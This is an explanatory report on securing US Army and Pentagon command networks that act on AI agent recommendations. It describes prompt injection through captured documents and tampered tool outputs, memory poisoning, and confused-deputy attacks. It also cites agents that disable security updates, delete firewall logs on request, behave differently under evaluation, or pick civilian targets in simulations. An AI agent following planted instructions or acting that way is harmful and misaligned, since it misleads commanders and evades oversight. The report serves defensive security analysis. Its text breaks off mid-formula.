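# Securing military command networks that rely on AI recommendations

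## Command networks that act on machine recommendations

Command and control, or C2, means the people, procedures and systems by which a commander directs forces. In a brigade headquarters, officers gather reports from scouts and sensors, mark on a map where friendly and enemy units are, work out what the brigade could do next, and send orders once the commander has chosen. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) quotes a definition that adds a legal element, the "lawful direction of assigned forces", so somebody must hold the authority behind each order. Armies are now adding decision-support systems to this work. This software analyses data and recommends actions to a person who decides.

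The usual argument for such software goes back to the American strategist John Boyd, who wanted to explain good decision-making in Korean War air combat. Boyd described fighting as a repeating cycle, the OODA loop: observe what is happening, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide, and act. As Drinkall reads it, the lesson of the loop in US doctrine is that success often goes to the side that completes the cycle faster and more accurately than its enemy.

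The US Army mostly talks about speed. Its new battlefield data and software platform is Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. Walker (2026), in *Army leaders encourage industry to 'bring your core strength'*, says the platform's goal is to let commanders decide faster than their adversaries. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, a release that followed a July 2026 field test, Army secretary Dan Driscoll goes further and says that whoever senses a target, processes the data and strikes fastest wins. That claim leaves out accuracy. If the data is false, a shorter cycle leads to the wrong action sooner, and fewer people have looked at the data beforehand.

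### From sensor to order

The recommendation chain is the path information takes from sensors and documents, through data links, fusion software and AI, to the person who decides. A hypothetical brigade, for example, must cross a river before dawn, with an enemy somewhere on the far bank. It can use a bridge, or a ford eight kilometres to the east.

Four sources feed the brigade's headquarters. A drone's camera sends video of the far bank. A ground radar near the ford produces a track, a running series of positions and speeds for one moving object. The brigade's vehicles determine their positions by satellite navigation and report them. Other units and higher headquarters send written intelligence reports, which enter the chain at the same place as sensor data and serve the same purpose, though they are not sensors in the ordinary sense.

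Radios, satellites and cables, known as data links, carry all this to the headquarters. They matter as much as the sensors because staff there know only what gets through.

Fusion software then combines the sources into one estimate of what is where. For example, it must determine whether the armoured vehicle in the drone video is the same object as the one moving on the radar. If so, the map should show one vehicle with a good position and a known speed, and if not, it should show two objects. Either way, the officer sees tidy symbols that leave out much of the disagreement between the sources.

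At this stage, AI analysis uses the map to predict what the enemy will do and suggest how the brigade could respond. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe the planning that would be automated. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. Staff first analyse the mission, then develop several courses of action (the military term for candidate plans), test them by wargaming or simulation, and choose one. In parallel, the ground and the enemy are studied to predict the enemy's own course of action. Park and colleagues want this work automated, but they warn that an imprecise study produces a wrong prediction, and that manoeuvre plans built on it can fail. They argue this from the structure of the process and offer no measured error rates, but the logic is hard to fault.

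In the brigade, a planning agent produces the recommendation. It ranks three courses of action:

1. Cross at the ford, because the drone shows armour near the bridge, the radar track is moving away from the ford, and a written report says that the enemy company there left yesterday.
2. Force the bridge under artillery fire.
3. Wait, and send a second drone.

An officer with the authority to do so approves the ford. The headquarters issues the order, and several hundred vehicles start to move.

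Sensors and links belong to Boyd's observe step, and fusion to his orient step. Drinkall sharply separates systems that support these steps by gathering and displaying battlefield data, such as the Army's TITAN ground stations, from systems that support the next step by suggesting what to do, such as Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project meant to produce draft plans and orders. The distinction is useful but imperfect, because a fused map that shows an empty ford partly determines the decision before any planning software runs.

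### Recognising, summarising, acting

AI does three different jobs along this chain, and each goes wrong in its own way.

Object-recognition models take an image and return a label, such as "tank", usually with a confidence score. The US military began using them at scale with Project Maven in 2017. Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer of the US Department of Defense, recalls in testimony to a House subcommittee that analysts then spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). Maven's models searched the video and, when an object of interest appeared, alerted an analyst, who still looked at the picture.

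Language models condense reports, answer questions about them and draft plans. Park and colleagues cite reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, now runs inside the Maven Smart System, the command platform that grew out of the 2017 project, where it helps to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. The choice of model matters for such work. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three commercial models acting as the governments in conflict. All three chose civilian targets in some runs, but Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. These models are now old, and nobody had adapted them for military use, so the rates are weak evidence about any fielded system. The difference between the models is more informative, because they faced the same scenarios.

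An AI agent is a program built on an AI model, usually a language model, that plans steps and uses tools to reach a goal. The War on the Rocks commentary *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* describes an agent as a model wrapped in tools, memory and planning loops. A language model can write that a ford looks passable, while an agent can query the terrain database, run a route planner, detect that one battalion is short of fuel and rank the options again. The agent needs access to other systems to do this.

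The brigade uses all three, and each one's output becomes the next one's input. Suppose the recognition model misses a camouflaged tank at the ford. The model worked from a picture and produced a score, but the planning agent receives only a database entry that lists no tank.

### What the United States is fielding

Walker quotes a senior Army acquisition official who insists that NGC2 is "not a single program, platform or product". For a plainer account there is the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) breaks NGC2 into four layers. Applications are the tools that soldiers see. The data layer gives those applications a common source and shares information through AI and other analytic services. Infrastructure supplies computing and storage, and transport moves data between users over radios and satellites. The Army requested about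 $3.3 billion for all this in fiscal year 2026:

| Layer | Requested, fiscal 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Application | 215 |
| Data | 140 |
| Infrastructure | 1,211 |
| Transport | 1,742 |

Nearly nine dollars in ten go to computers, radios and satellite links, while the two cheap layers at the top produce the recommendation.

Many companies supply software for those layers. In August 2026, Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reported more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in one interface built around Lattice, the software of the defence company Anduril. Anduril also leads work on the common data layer, with the software companies Palantir and Raft as partners, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reports $93.6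 million over one year for nine companies to write further applications, and a separate contract for Anduril worth up to $1.8 billion.

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put data in, take data out or interfere with it. Each new application adds to it. The common data layer changes the attack surface too, because a false record there can reach every application that reads from the layer. When each system kept its own data, the same record might have affected only one system. An internal Army memo had already criticised the prototype's security in 2025.

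Two divisions have NGC2 in some form: the 4th Infantry Division has the full set of hardware and software, and the 25th tested a second software prototype on older network equipment. The prototype phase ended with the July 2026 test in the Californian desert, and the U.S. Army named the headquarters of I Corps, which commands forces in the Indo-Pacific, as next in line. Anduril expects the whole corps to have NGC2 by the end of 2027, according to Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army's I Corps*. The corps commander is less definite; *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that he tied the timeline to the resources available. For the wider Army, GAO found a tentative goal of 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but no unit-by-unit schedule and no estimate of the lifetime cost.

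The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration rebranded the Department of War, announced Agent Network in June 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Stanley's office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The network builds on Palantir's command software, which underpins the Maven Smart System, and uses software from Lumbra, a newer company, to coordinate agents. MeriTalk reports that the first uses concern military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that the department wants units to draw agents from a common network instead of building their own.

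The announcement promises rigorous testing and gives no fielding date or performance figures. It also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which describes the end of the decision chain. An agent that scans everything and presents a commander with a few options has still selected what the commander considers, and much of what is needed to secure these networks follows from that.

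Most of the public detail concerns the United States, so Drinkall limited his survey of contracts to that country. He notes that Britain has tried language models in training simulations and in tools that combine intelligence sources, and that China treats AI in military planning as a national priority. Stanley briefly mentions a digital environment that NATO and the European Union share with the United States to coordinate aid and training support for Ukraine, which is a different task from ranking battle plans. Park and colleagues say that several countries are developing planning systems and that secrecy makes their maturity hard to judge. The limited public record is therefore weak evidence of what forces outside the United States have.

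### When a force depends on a recommendation

A force depends on a recommendation when it lacks the time, staff or data to decide without it. It can test this by asking whether its headquarters could still decide in time if the recommendation were removed. The brigade could compare the video, radar track, vehicle positions and reports and choose a crossing itself if it had three hours and a full planning staff, but not if it had ten minutes and two tired captains.

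Dependence differs from automation bias, which is the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Training might reduce that habit, but dependence comes from an officer's circumstances, so even a very suspicious officer can be stuck in it.

Stanley's testimony is the best public evidence that a large force is moving towards acting on machine recommendations, although he presents it as good news. He credits the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and with compressing targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere he says the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. He defines neither measure, and he was speaking for his own programme to the subcommittee that oversees it. Still, 13,000 targets spread evenly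 over every day from 1 February to his appearance on 14 May would be about 126 a day. He says that scaling up operations in Iraq and Afghanistan meant adding people. If staff numbers no longer grow with the target list, it is difficult to see how people could do the work by hand. He gives no error rate and no comparison with an unaided staff.

The Army is also trying to make its command posts smaller, and the NGC2 prototype is central to that effort (DefenseScoop, 2026). Smaller posts are better protected from detection and artillery, but they may have fewer people to plan without the software. GAO reports a 30-month plan to replace some older network and computing equipment, which could eventually remove the old means of accessing the data.

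The July test suggests that the trial divisions hadn't reached that point. DefenseScoop found that hardware overheated in the desert, connections dropped fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data that soldiers wanted. Axios reported that some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. A unit that keeps its whiteboard current can carry on if it loses its tablets. But better software will remove the reason for keeping the whiteboard, so dependence on the system should grow as it improves.

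### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort the harm an attack can do under three headings. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Integrity means that the information and the software that handles it are as they should be, with no unauthorised changes. Availability means that people can use the system when they need it.

If the enemy reads the brigade's plan, the brigade loses confidentiality, and enemy guns may be waiting at the ford. If the data links fail, the brigade loses availability. Screens freeze or go blank, and the staff switch to paper. Explosives can cause this as well as hacking. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the 2026 campaign. If someone alters the report about the enemy company to say the company left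 when it stayed, the brigade loses the integrity of its data. The screens keep working, the planning agent ranks the ford first and gives sensible reasons, and the officer approves.

Once a command network relies on machine recommendations, integrity arguably matters more than availability or confidentiality. People tend to notice an outage, and a leak leaves the brigade's own picture of the battlefield accurate. But a corrupted recommendation looks like a sound one, and the brigade carries it out just as competently. Dependence makes this worse, because an officer who relies on a recommendation for lack of time or staff also lacks the time or staff to check it.

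The order of priority has exceptions. A leak that reveals the headquarters' position can get everyone in it killed, even if every database is intact. For a brigade that can no longer plan by hand, an outage at a critical time might do as much harm as false information.

Integrity has to cover the model as well as stored data, since Drinkall's simulations show how far advice can change when another model takes over. Engineers' usual definition of integrity, that nobody altered the data in transit, is also too narrow for a battlefield. If a camera films an inflatable tank, encryption will deliver the video unaltered to a fusion program that wrongly puts a tank on the map, even though every link worked as designed.

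The headings can also overlap. If the enemy jams the link from the radar at the ford, the map may go on showing the last track, moving away, with no mark to show that it is twenty minutes old. The jamming starts as a loss of availability, but it leaves the officer with a map that falsely shows the ford as clear.

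## How AI agents add ways to attack a command network

A brigade headquarters choosing between a bridge and a ford can have a staff captain draw up the courses of action by hand. It can also run a fixed program, whose steps its developers wrote in advance, to compare the routes by distance, fuel and known enemy positions, or it can use an AI planning agent. An enemy who falsifies the map can mislead all three, but the agent also gives the enemy some ways to attack that the captain and the program do not.

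Six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) describe these openings in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the six, released the guidance on 30 April 2026 and recommended it for both the defence sector and civilian infrastructure. The guidance uses examples from offices, but most apply to a military headquarters with little change.

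### What an attacker gains from an agent

A fixed program reads specific values from specific fields, so a paragraph written in the remarks field of a patrol report doesn't change its route calculation. A language model receives its instructions and the information it analyzes as one stream of text, and nothing reliably keeps the two apart. An enemy can therefore plant a sentence in a document that the brigade is likely to capture or intercept, and word it so that the model follows it as an instruction. This attack, called prompt injection, lets an outsider steer the agent without breaking into any computer. An officer who read the same sentence would probably report it to the intelligence officer instead of following it.

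The agent also holds credentials for the systems it queries, usually secret keys or tokens. The agencies warn that attackers can steal them when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or protects them poorly. The thief can then act as the agent. Misuse of the captain's login is easier to notice because she works beside people who know her and she sleeps. Queries to nine databases at four in the morning would look odd from her account but normal from an agent's.

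An AI agent's tools give an attacker a way to change things. The agent picks its tools as it runs, partly by reading their descriptions, whereas a fixed program calls its functions in an order its developers set. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that an attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name close to that of a genuine one. The text a tool returns also goes back into the model, so a compromised weather service could answer a question about river levels and add an instruction to delete a radar track.

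Many agents keep notes from earlier tasks and look them up later, so a single deception can have lasting effects. If the enemy plants a false note that the radar near the ford gives false alarms after rain, the agent may discount that radar on every wet night, long after the document that carried the note is gone. Staff officers also hold false beliefs from one week to the next, but they argue with each other and eventually rotate out.

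The agent then passes its results to other agents, so an attacker who can influence one agent may be able to influence others that never handle outside data. Agents can work faster than anyone can monitor them, so people have less chance to interrupt the process than they would in a human staff.

### The five groups of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into five groups. Privilege risks come from an agent's permissions. An agent with more access than its task needs turns a small compromise into a large one, and the agencies say designers often grant permissions too broadly from the start. One of their examples is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person who asked. The remedy is least privilege, giving a user or program only the access its current task needs.

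Design and configuration risks come from mistakes in how an organisation sets up the system. In the agencies' scenario, a company adds a third-party scheduling component to its customer-support agent without properly reviewing the component's access. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps using authorisations it stored at start-up, and because the company has not separated its agents well, the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A brigade could make the same mistake if it cleared an agent to read a neighbouring unit's plans for one operation and never withdrew the permission.

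Behaviour risks cover agents that do something nobody intended, with or without an enemy's help. An agent tasked with keeping a system running might switch off security updates because they require a restart. Similarly, a planning agent tasked with saving time might stop querying the slowest sensor. The agencies also describe an insider who asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. This group also includes prompt injection, data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns), and agents that behave differently under evaluation, which makes test results harder to rely on.

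Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside systems. In the agencies' scenario, several failures combine to give an attacker control of an agent. The scenario starts with a small flaw in the software that coordinates the agents. They keep replanning and handing each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of computing resources. Some then produce invented results, which the next agents accept as true. While the system is degraded, one agent selects a malicious tool, the tool sends harmful instructions back into the system, and the attacker gains control of a second agent.

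A less noticeable version of this failure may be more dangerous to the brigade. One agent summarises a false report that the enemy company has left the ford. The planning agent treats the summary as fact and ranks the ford first, and a logistics agent starts moving fuel there. A fourth agent, which writes the situation summary, lists the fuel movement as evidence that the ford is usable. The four agents now appear to the officer to agree, although they all relied on the same false report.

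Accountability risks arise because it is hard to tell afterwards which agent caused an error when several contribute to an action and each keeps its own logs. The same prompt may also produce a different action the next time. If the brigade drives into an ambush, investigators might be unable to say whether the report, the summary or the ranking was at fault, but they would still have to decide whether to use the same agents for the next crossing.

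The agencies invented these scenarios to illustrate the risks, and they offer no count of real incidents. They also concede that tests for agent security are so immature that reliable validation is "nearly impossible". The guidance is therefore expert judgement. It deserves weight because six agencies with access to secret reporting agreed on it, and four of them are not American.

### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

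For privilege risks, the agencies use a scenario about purchasing that goes roughly as follows:

1. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and deal with vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and accept it without checks.
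3. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, one that nobody thought worth protecting.
4. Through that tool, the attacker sends carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker had no authority to touch.
5. The logs show a trusted agent doing its ordinary job, so no alarm goes off.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack: an attacker tricks a program into using access that the attacker lacks. The agencies' wording, that the attacker "inherits" the agent's privileges, blurs the difference between this and credential theft, in which the attacker copies the agent's key and uses it. Here the key never leaves the agent, so changing it doesn't stop the attack, and a check on the agent's identity succeeds because the request really does come from the agent. Checking each request separately, as zero-trust designs do,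 helps only if the check also covers who is behind the request and whether the task calls for it.

The brigade's planning agent could be a deputy of this kind. Suppose it can write to the track database so that it can merge duplicate entries. The enemy cannot reach that database but has compromised the weather service, and adds a line to the forecast saying that the track at the ford duplicates one near the bridge. The agent merges the two tracks. The map now shows one vehicle near the bridge and none at the ford, and the log lists the merge as routine maintenance.

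### Low-risk tasks and battle management

The guidance's most restrictive advice, a single sentence in its introduction, is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The US Department of Defense has gone much further. Its January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) gave Agent Network the job of developing agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The network launched in June, within about two months of the guidance's release by the NSA, which is part of the department.

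The advice is not binding, so this is not quite a breach, and the six agencies acknowledge that agents already support mission-critical work in defence. Still, Agent Network satisfies part of the advice at most. A defender could say that its agents only prepare options and a person decides, which resembles the human approval that the agencies want for high-impact actions. But an agent that scans intelligence systems handles sensitive material whoever decides, and choosing where several hundred vehicles will cross a river is not a low-risk task. That choice is also hard to reverse, and the agencies want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices and tests mature.

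On a fair reading, battle management falls outside what the six agencies recommend. The department may still be right to go ahead, since an enemy that plans faster is also a danger. But it has to show that its controls offset the added risk, and the office in charge has struggled with access control on a simpler system. In May 2026 the department's internal auditor, the DoW Inspector General (2026), reported on Advana, a repository that collects data from 437 financial and other systems and is run by the office that leads Agent Network. The office had connected 78 of 387 source systems before it had data-sharing agreements with them. The auditors also found fault with how it had granted privileged access to 26 of 29 users. Advana does not plan battles, but securing a network of agents also depends on knowing what each source supplies and granting privileged access carefully.

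### The Army memo of September 2025

The most detailed public criticism of NGC2's security is an internal Army memo on the prototype, which Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed on 5 September 2025. Pomerleau first reported the memo for Breaking Defense in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Stone (2025) covered it for Reuters two days later in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*.

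Chiulli's first complaint was that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* adds that the platform had no role-based access control, the usual way to tie permissions to a person's job, and that this went against the Pentagon's zero-trust principles.

The platform also did not log what users did, so there would have been no record of someone misusing classified information. It hosted applications from outside companies without the Army having assessed the applications' security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Those counts may overstate the risk, because scanning tools commonly flag problems that turn out to be harmless, but nobody had yet checked.

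These faults make each other worse. An intruder can get in through a flaw in one application and use open access to reach the others, with no logs to reveal the intrusion. Chiulli concluded that the platform was a very high risk because of the likelihood of an enemy gaining "persistent undetectable access". Pomerleau reports that Chiulli blamed an apparent rush to add capabilities without oversight. The published findings are about ordinary access control, not AI, but an agent running under a soldier's account could have reached everything on the platform, making it about as powerful a confused deputy as the network allowed.

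Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Stone many of the issues took days or weeks to fix and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes a statement in which he credited the Army's streamlined security process with finding the problems quickly and putting mitigations in place. According to dev.ua, Army officials also said a field exercise on 15 September, ten days after the memo, took place "without delay".

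Garciga has a point, since a security office exists to find such faults, and it is better to find them in an early prototype than in a system that a deployed corps is using. But the replies do not address every criticism. Palantir's reply covered its own platform, while Chiulli was assessing the combined system and the outside applications on it. Garciga's remaining application concerns flaws in code, and gives little indication of whether the Army had begun to restrict and record what users could do. The exercise took place on time, which shows that the Army was willing to proceed but not that an intruder would have failed.

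Later reports suggest real improvement, at least with outside software. Axios found that by August 2026 every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before joining the platform, and the Army had turned away vendors that could not meet its security requirements. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the platform's defences alongside the tests. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that Army leaders consider managing identities, credentials and access key to the programme. The U.S. Army says that the 4th Infantry Division fought through cyber and electromagnetic attacks in its May 2026 exercise, but does not say how often the attackers got in. Nearly all of this information comes from the Army. When GAO examined the Army's evaluation of a test early in 2026, a review of system vulnerabilities was still among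 the tasks for future tests.

### One compromised application out of forty

Even if the Army has fixed everything in the memo, new applications can bring new faults, and small risks add up across many applications. Suppose NGC2 has exactly 40 applications, each with a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, and a break-in at one doesn't affect the chance of a break-in at another. The chance that all 40 get through the year is then 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance that an attacker compromises at least one.

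The 1% figure is invented, and the total depends heavily on it. At 0.1% per application the total falls to 4%, and at 5% it rises to 87%. Real data do not establish the correct figure. In 2019 the DoD Inspector General, the same auditor under its earlier name, reported that 126 defence contractors had disclosed 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. Some of those incidents were stolen laptops and phones, and a rate cannot be calculated without the total number of contractors.

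The weaker assumption is that the applications are independent. Many come from different companies but rely on Anduril's Lattice and, as Executive Gov reports, a cloud data layer built on Palantir's Foundry. An attacker who compromised a shared component might reach every application at once. This arrangement may last, because Anduril's role is part of a ten-year Army contract worth up to $20 billion, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

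People often assume that shared suppliers simply raise the 33%. If each application's own risk stays at about 1%, they actually lower it, because the failures bunch together:

| Where each application's 1% risk comes from | At least one compromised | All 40 compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Its own flaws | 33% | practically zero |
| Half its own flaws, half a shared supplier | 19% | 0.5% |
| A shared supplier only | 1% | 1% |

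The bottom row has far fewer bad years, but it probably represents the greatest danger to a command network. Staff can compare one bad application's output with that of the other 39, but if all 40 are bad, they have nothing on the platform to compare it with.

Shared credentials are worse still, because they keep all the separate ways in and remove the limit on the damage. If every application in the top row held a login that worked on all the others, the 33% chance of losing at least one application would become a 33% chance of losing all 40. The prototype that Chiulli described came close to this, because any authorised user could open everything. An agent that holds a login for every application can have the same effect, even on a network that keeps those logins properly separate.

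An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Axios reports that commanders asked the vendors for a single login with layered security controls in the background. That change makes sense for soldiers, but it makes the background controls much more important.

### What Chinese and Russian writers propose to attack

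Military writers in China and Russia have long argued for attacks on an opponent's decision-making. Jeffrey Engstrom's RAND study *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), which draws on Chinese military publications, found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sees war as a contest between whole systems of forces. The PLA aims to paralyse the opposing system instead of destroying it unit by unit. Its targets include the flow of information, command and control, and the enemy's tempo of operations, so a common data layer that serves 40 applications fits the list well.

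The Russian idea of reflexive control is closer to the brigade's problem. Timothy Thomas, in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (2004), explains it as giving an opponent specially prepared information so that he freely makes the decision you want. Thomas adds that the theory applies to computer-based decision-making as well as to human minds. One example would be a false report that leads an officer to approve the ford. If an agent also reads the reports, the attacker can try to deceive it too.

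Both studies are older than today's language-model agents, so they are only weak evidence that either military has worked out how to attack such agents. They are good evidence of what the two militaries want to disrupt.

### Older networks and human staffs

An advocate of NGC2 could accept most of this but argue that other military systems have also had security weaknesses. The Army's earlier battlefield network, WIN-T Increment 2, was already in 11 of its 32 combat brigades when Carrier Management (2016) listed it among defence systems with major cyber vulnerabilities. The DoD Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* found that officials did not consistently check whether their security controls worked.

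Human staffs have sometimes been deceived too. In 1944 the Allies used double agents, dummy equipment and fake radio traffic to convince German commanders that Normandy was a diversion, and the Germans kept divisions near Calais for weeks after the landings.

These cases show that command networks were insecure before agents were added, but they do not rule out that the new network is worse. The comparison now matters in practice. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps, headquartered at Fort Hood, is the first unit to replace an older network with the prototype under the Army's new fielding process.

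The public record does not show whether older systems or newer ones are easier to break into. Auditors and testers found serious faults in both, but without rates there is no way to rank them. NGC2 may well be better at detecting an intruder. During recent testing, its monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked for a compromise. Axios does not report what they found, so it could have been a false alarm, but a collection of separate older systems would have had difficulty reacting that way.

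A successful attack seems to spread further among AI agents than among human officers. An enemy who deceives a captain has misled one headquarters and must start again with the next. If 11 divisions run copies of the same agent, a text that deceives one copy will probably deceive the others. A developer can correct every copy in a day or so, whereas retraining a generation of captains takes years, but the first attack may decide a battle before the correction arrives.

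The U.S. Army quotes its secretary, Driscoll, as arguing that the country's biggest risk is moving too slowly. He could be right even if NGC2 is easier to deceive than a human staff, as long as its recommendations are sound often enough for the extra speed to help overall. An enemy who attacks the recommendations is trying to make them too unreliable for that, so trials that measure only speed cannot show whether Driscoll is right.

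Stone reports that howitzer crews using Anduril's software fired 26 missions in a live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, alongside crews using the older system, and that Anduril said its side fired in seconds while the other struggled with delays. For a better experiment, the Army could repeat the exercise with a hostile team attacking both sides, and count how many rounds each side sends to the wrong place.

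## Zero trust: checking every request from people, devices and agents

The NGC2 prototype that Chiulli criticised in 2025 let any authorised user open every application and all the data after logging in. Zero trust, a security design that checks each request for access, would end this. It never grants access on the basis of network location, so it checks even a request from a general's laptop inside the headquarters. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, set out the principle in 2010. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned it into a reference design, Special Publication 800-207.

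The older approach relied on a strong perimeter, with fewer checks on anyone inside it. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) abandons that approach because "our adversaries are in our networks" already. A defender who accepts this has to limit how far an intruder can get.

### Decision points, enforcement points and segments

NIST's design uses two components to check requests. A policy enforcement point sits in front of a resource, such as the database of radar tracks, and holds each request until a policy decision point allows or denies it. The decision point is software that applies the organisation's rules to the information it has about the request. One decision point can serve many enforcement points, so an administrator can change a rule once for the whole network. It is also an attractive target, because an attacker who controls it can gain access to every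 resource, and one who disconnects it may be able to block all access.

The decision point uses signals that include the requester's identity and role, the condition of the device (such as whether it has current updates), the sensitivity of the data, the time, and the account's recent behaviour. The rules can be fixed conditions that a request must meet, or the software can combine the signals into a score. A score can flag a request that breaks no rule but is slightly unusual in every detail. But an officer who moves to the alternate command post at night and borrows a tablet will produce unusual signals much like those of a thief.

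The NSA's January 2026 implementation guidelines require checks to continue after login. Brian Soby, a security executive quoted in ITPro's *What security teams need to know*, considers this one of their strengths because, he says, most successful attacks now happen after the attacker has logged in. His company sells protection for online applications, so he has an interest in the point, but a thief with a valid password does pass a login check. Soby also warns that many organisations control only who can connect to the network and forget that each application makes its own access decisions. This warning is relevant to NGC2, which has more than 40 applications.

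Segmentation divides the network into small zones with an enforcement point at each boundary. A network with 40 applications has 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible routes from one application to another. If each application needs to call only three others, the network can allow 120 routes and block the rest, more than 90% of the total. An intruder in the weather service then has no direct route to the fuel records. The common data layer weakens this protection because every application needs an open route to it.

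### One request for a radar track

Suppose a captain in the brigade's headquarters asks the planning agent to compare the bridge and the ford. The agent needs the latest radar track near the ford. Under zero trust, the request could go like this:

1. The captain has logged in, and her device has passed its checks. An identity service gives the agent a credential that names the agent, the captain and the task, and that expires after 15 minutes.
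2. The agent asks the track database for tracks within two kilometres of the ford. It presents the credential and proves that it holds the matching secret key.
3. The enforcement point in front of the database holds the request and sends its details to the decision point.
4. The decision point checks that the agent is on the list of approved agents, that the captain may see this data, that comparing the crossings requires it, and that nothing about the agent's recent behaviour looks wrong.
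5. The decision point returns "allow", for reading those tracks only. A request to delete one would have failed.
6. The database sends the track over an encrypted connection, and the enforcement point records the agent, the captain, the task, the data and the decision.
7. Two minutes later the agent wants an update, and steps 2 to 6 happen again.

NIST's document recommends a decision per session, and a session can cover many requests. Step 7 follows the stricter Five Eyes guidance on agents, which calls for a central decision on each request.

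The delay is probably tolerable for planning. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that proposes a version of the design for AI, estimates that one policy decision takes anywhere from under a millisecond to tens of milliseconds. These figures are planning assumptions and were not measured for the paper. If a check took 50 milliseconds and the agent made 200 calls to compare the crossings, the checks would add ten seconds. A brigade with three hours can easily accept that delay, but a crew defending against an incoming missile can't. The preprint suggests that systems used for such defense might have to let some requests through and examine them afterwards.

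### What agents need beyond a user account

Unlike a soldier, an AI agent can run in several copies, start helper agents and make hundreds of requests in a minute, so the rules for human accounts don't fully suit it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies list controls to address this.

Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates. If the planning, fuel and weather agents share a key, nobody can tell from the log which of them requested the track, and replacing a stolen key interrupts all three. The agencies also call for keeping a registry of approved agents, refusing any agent or key not in it, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running. This comparison can reveal agents started without permission.

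Agents should also authenticate each other, so that an impostor cannot pose as the track database. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of systems in which agents exchange messages. Attacks that included impersonating another agent succeeded up to 100% of the time where the systems lacked adequate safeguards. That is a worst case, but it shows why an agent's name on a message is not enough to prove who sent it.

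A key proves little if someone has altered the program that holds it, so the agencies recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. Attestation does not check what the agent has read, so an agent with intact code can still follow an instruction that an enemy planted in a report.

The agencies want organisations to replace permanent secrets with short-lived credentials that expire when the job ends, and to issue access for high-impact actions only when it is needed. A thief who copies the planning agent's 15-minute credential has at most 15 minutes to use it. However, the agent needs a working connection to the identity service every 15 minutes to renew its credential.

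Access should also depend on the task and on the person the agent serves. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* states the rule most clearly: an agent may never exceed the permissions of the person who delegated the work, and the task can narrow them further. If A is everything the agent is ever allowed to do, P is what the person may do and T is what the task requires, then the agent's permissions at any moment are

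A ∩ P ∩ T,

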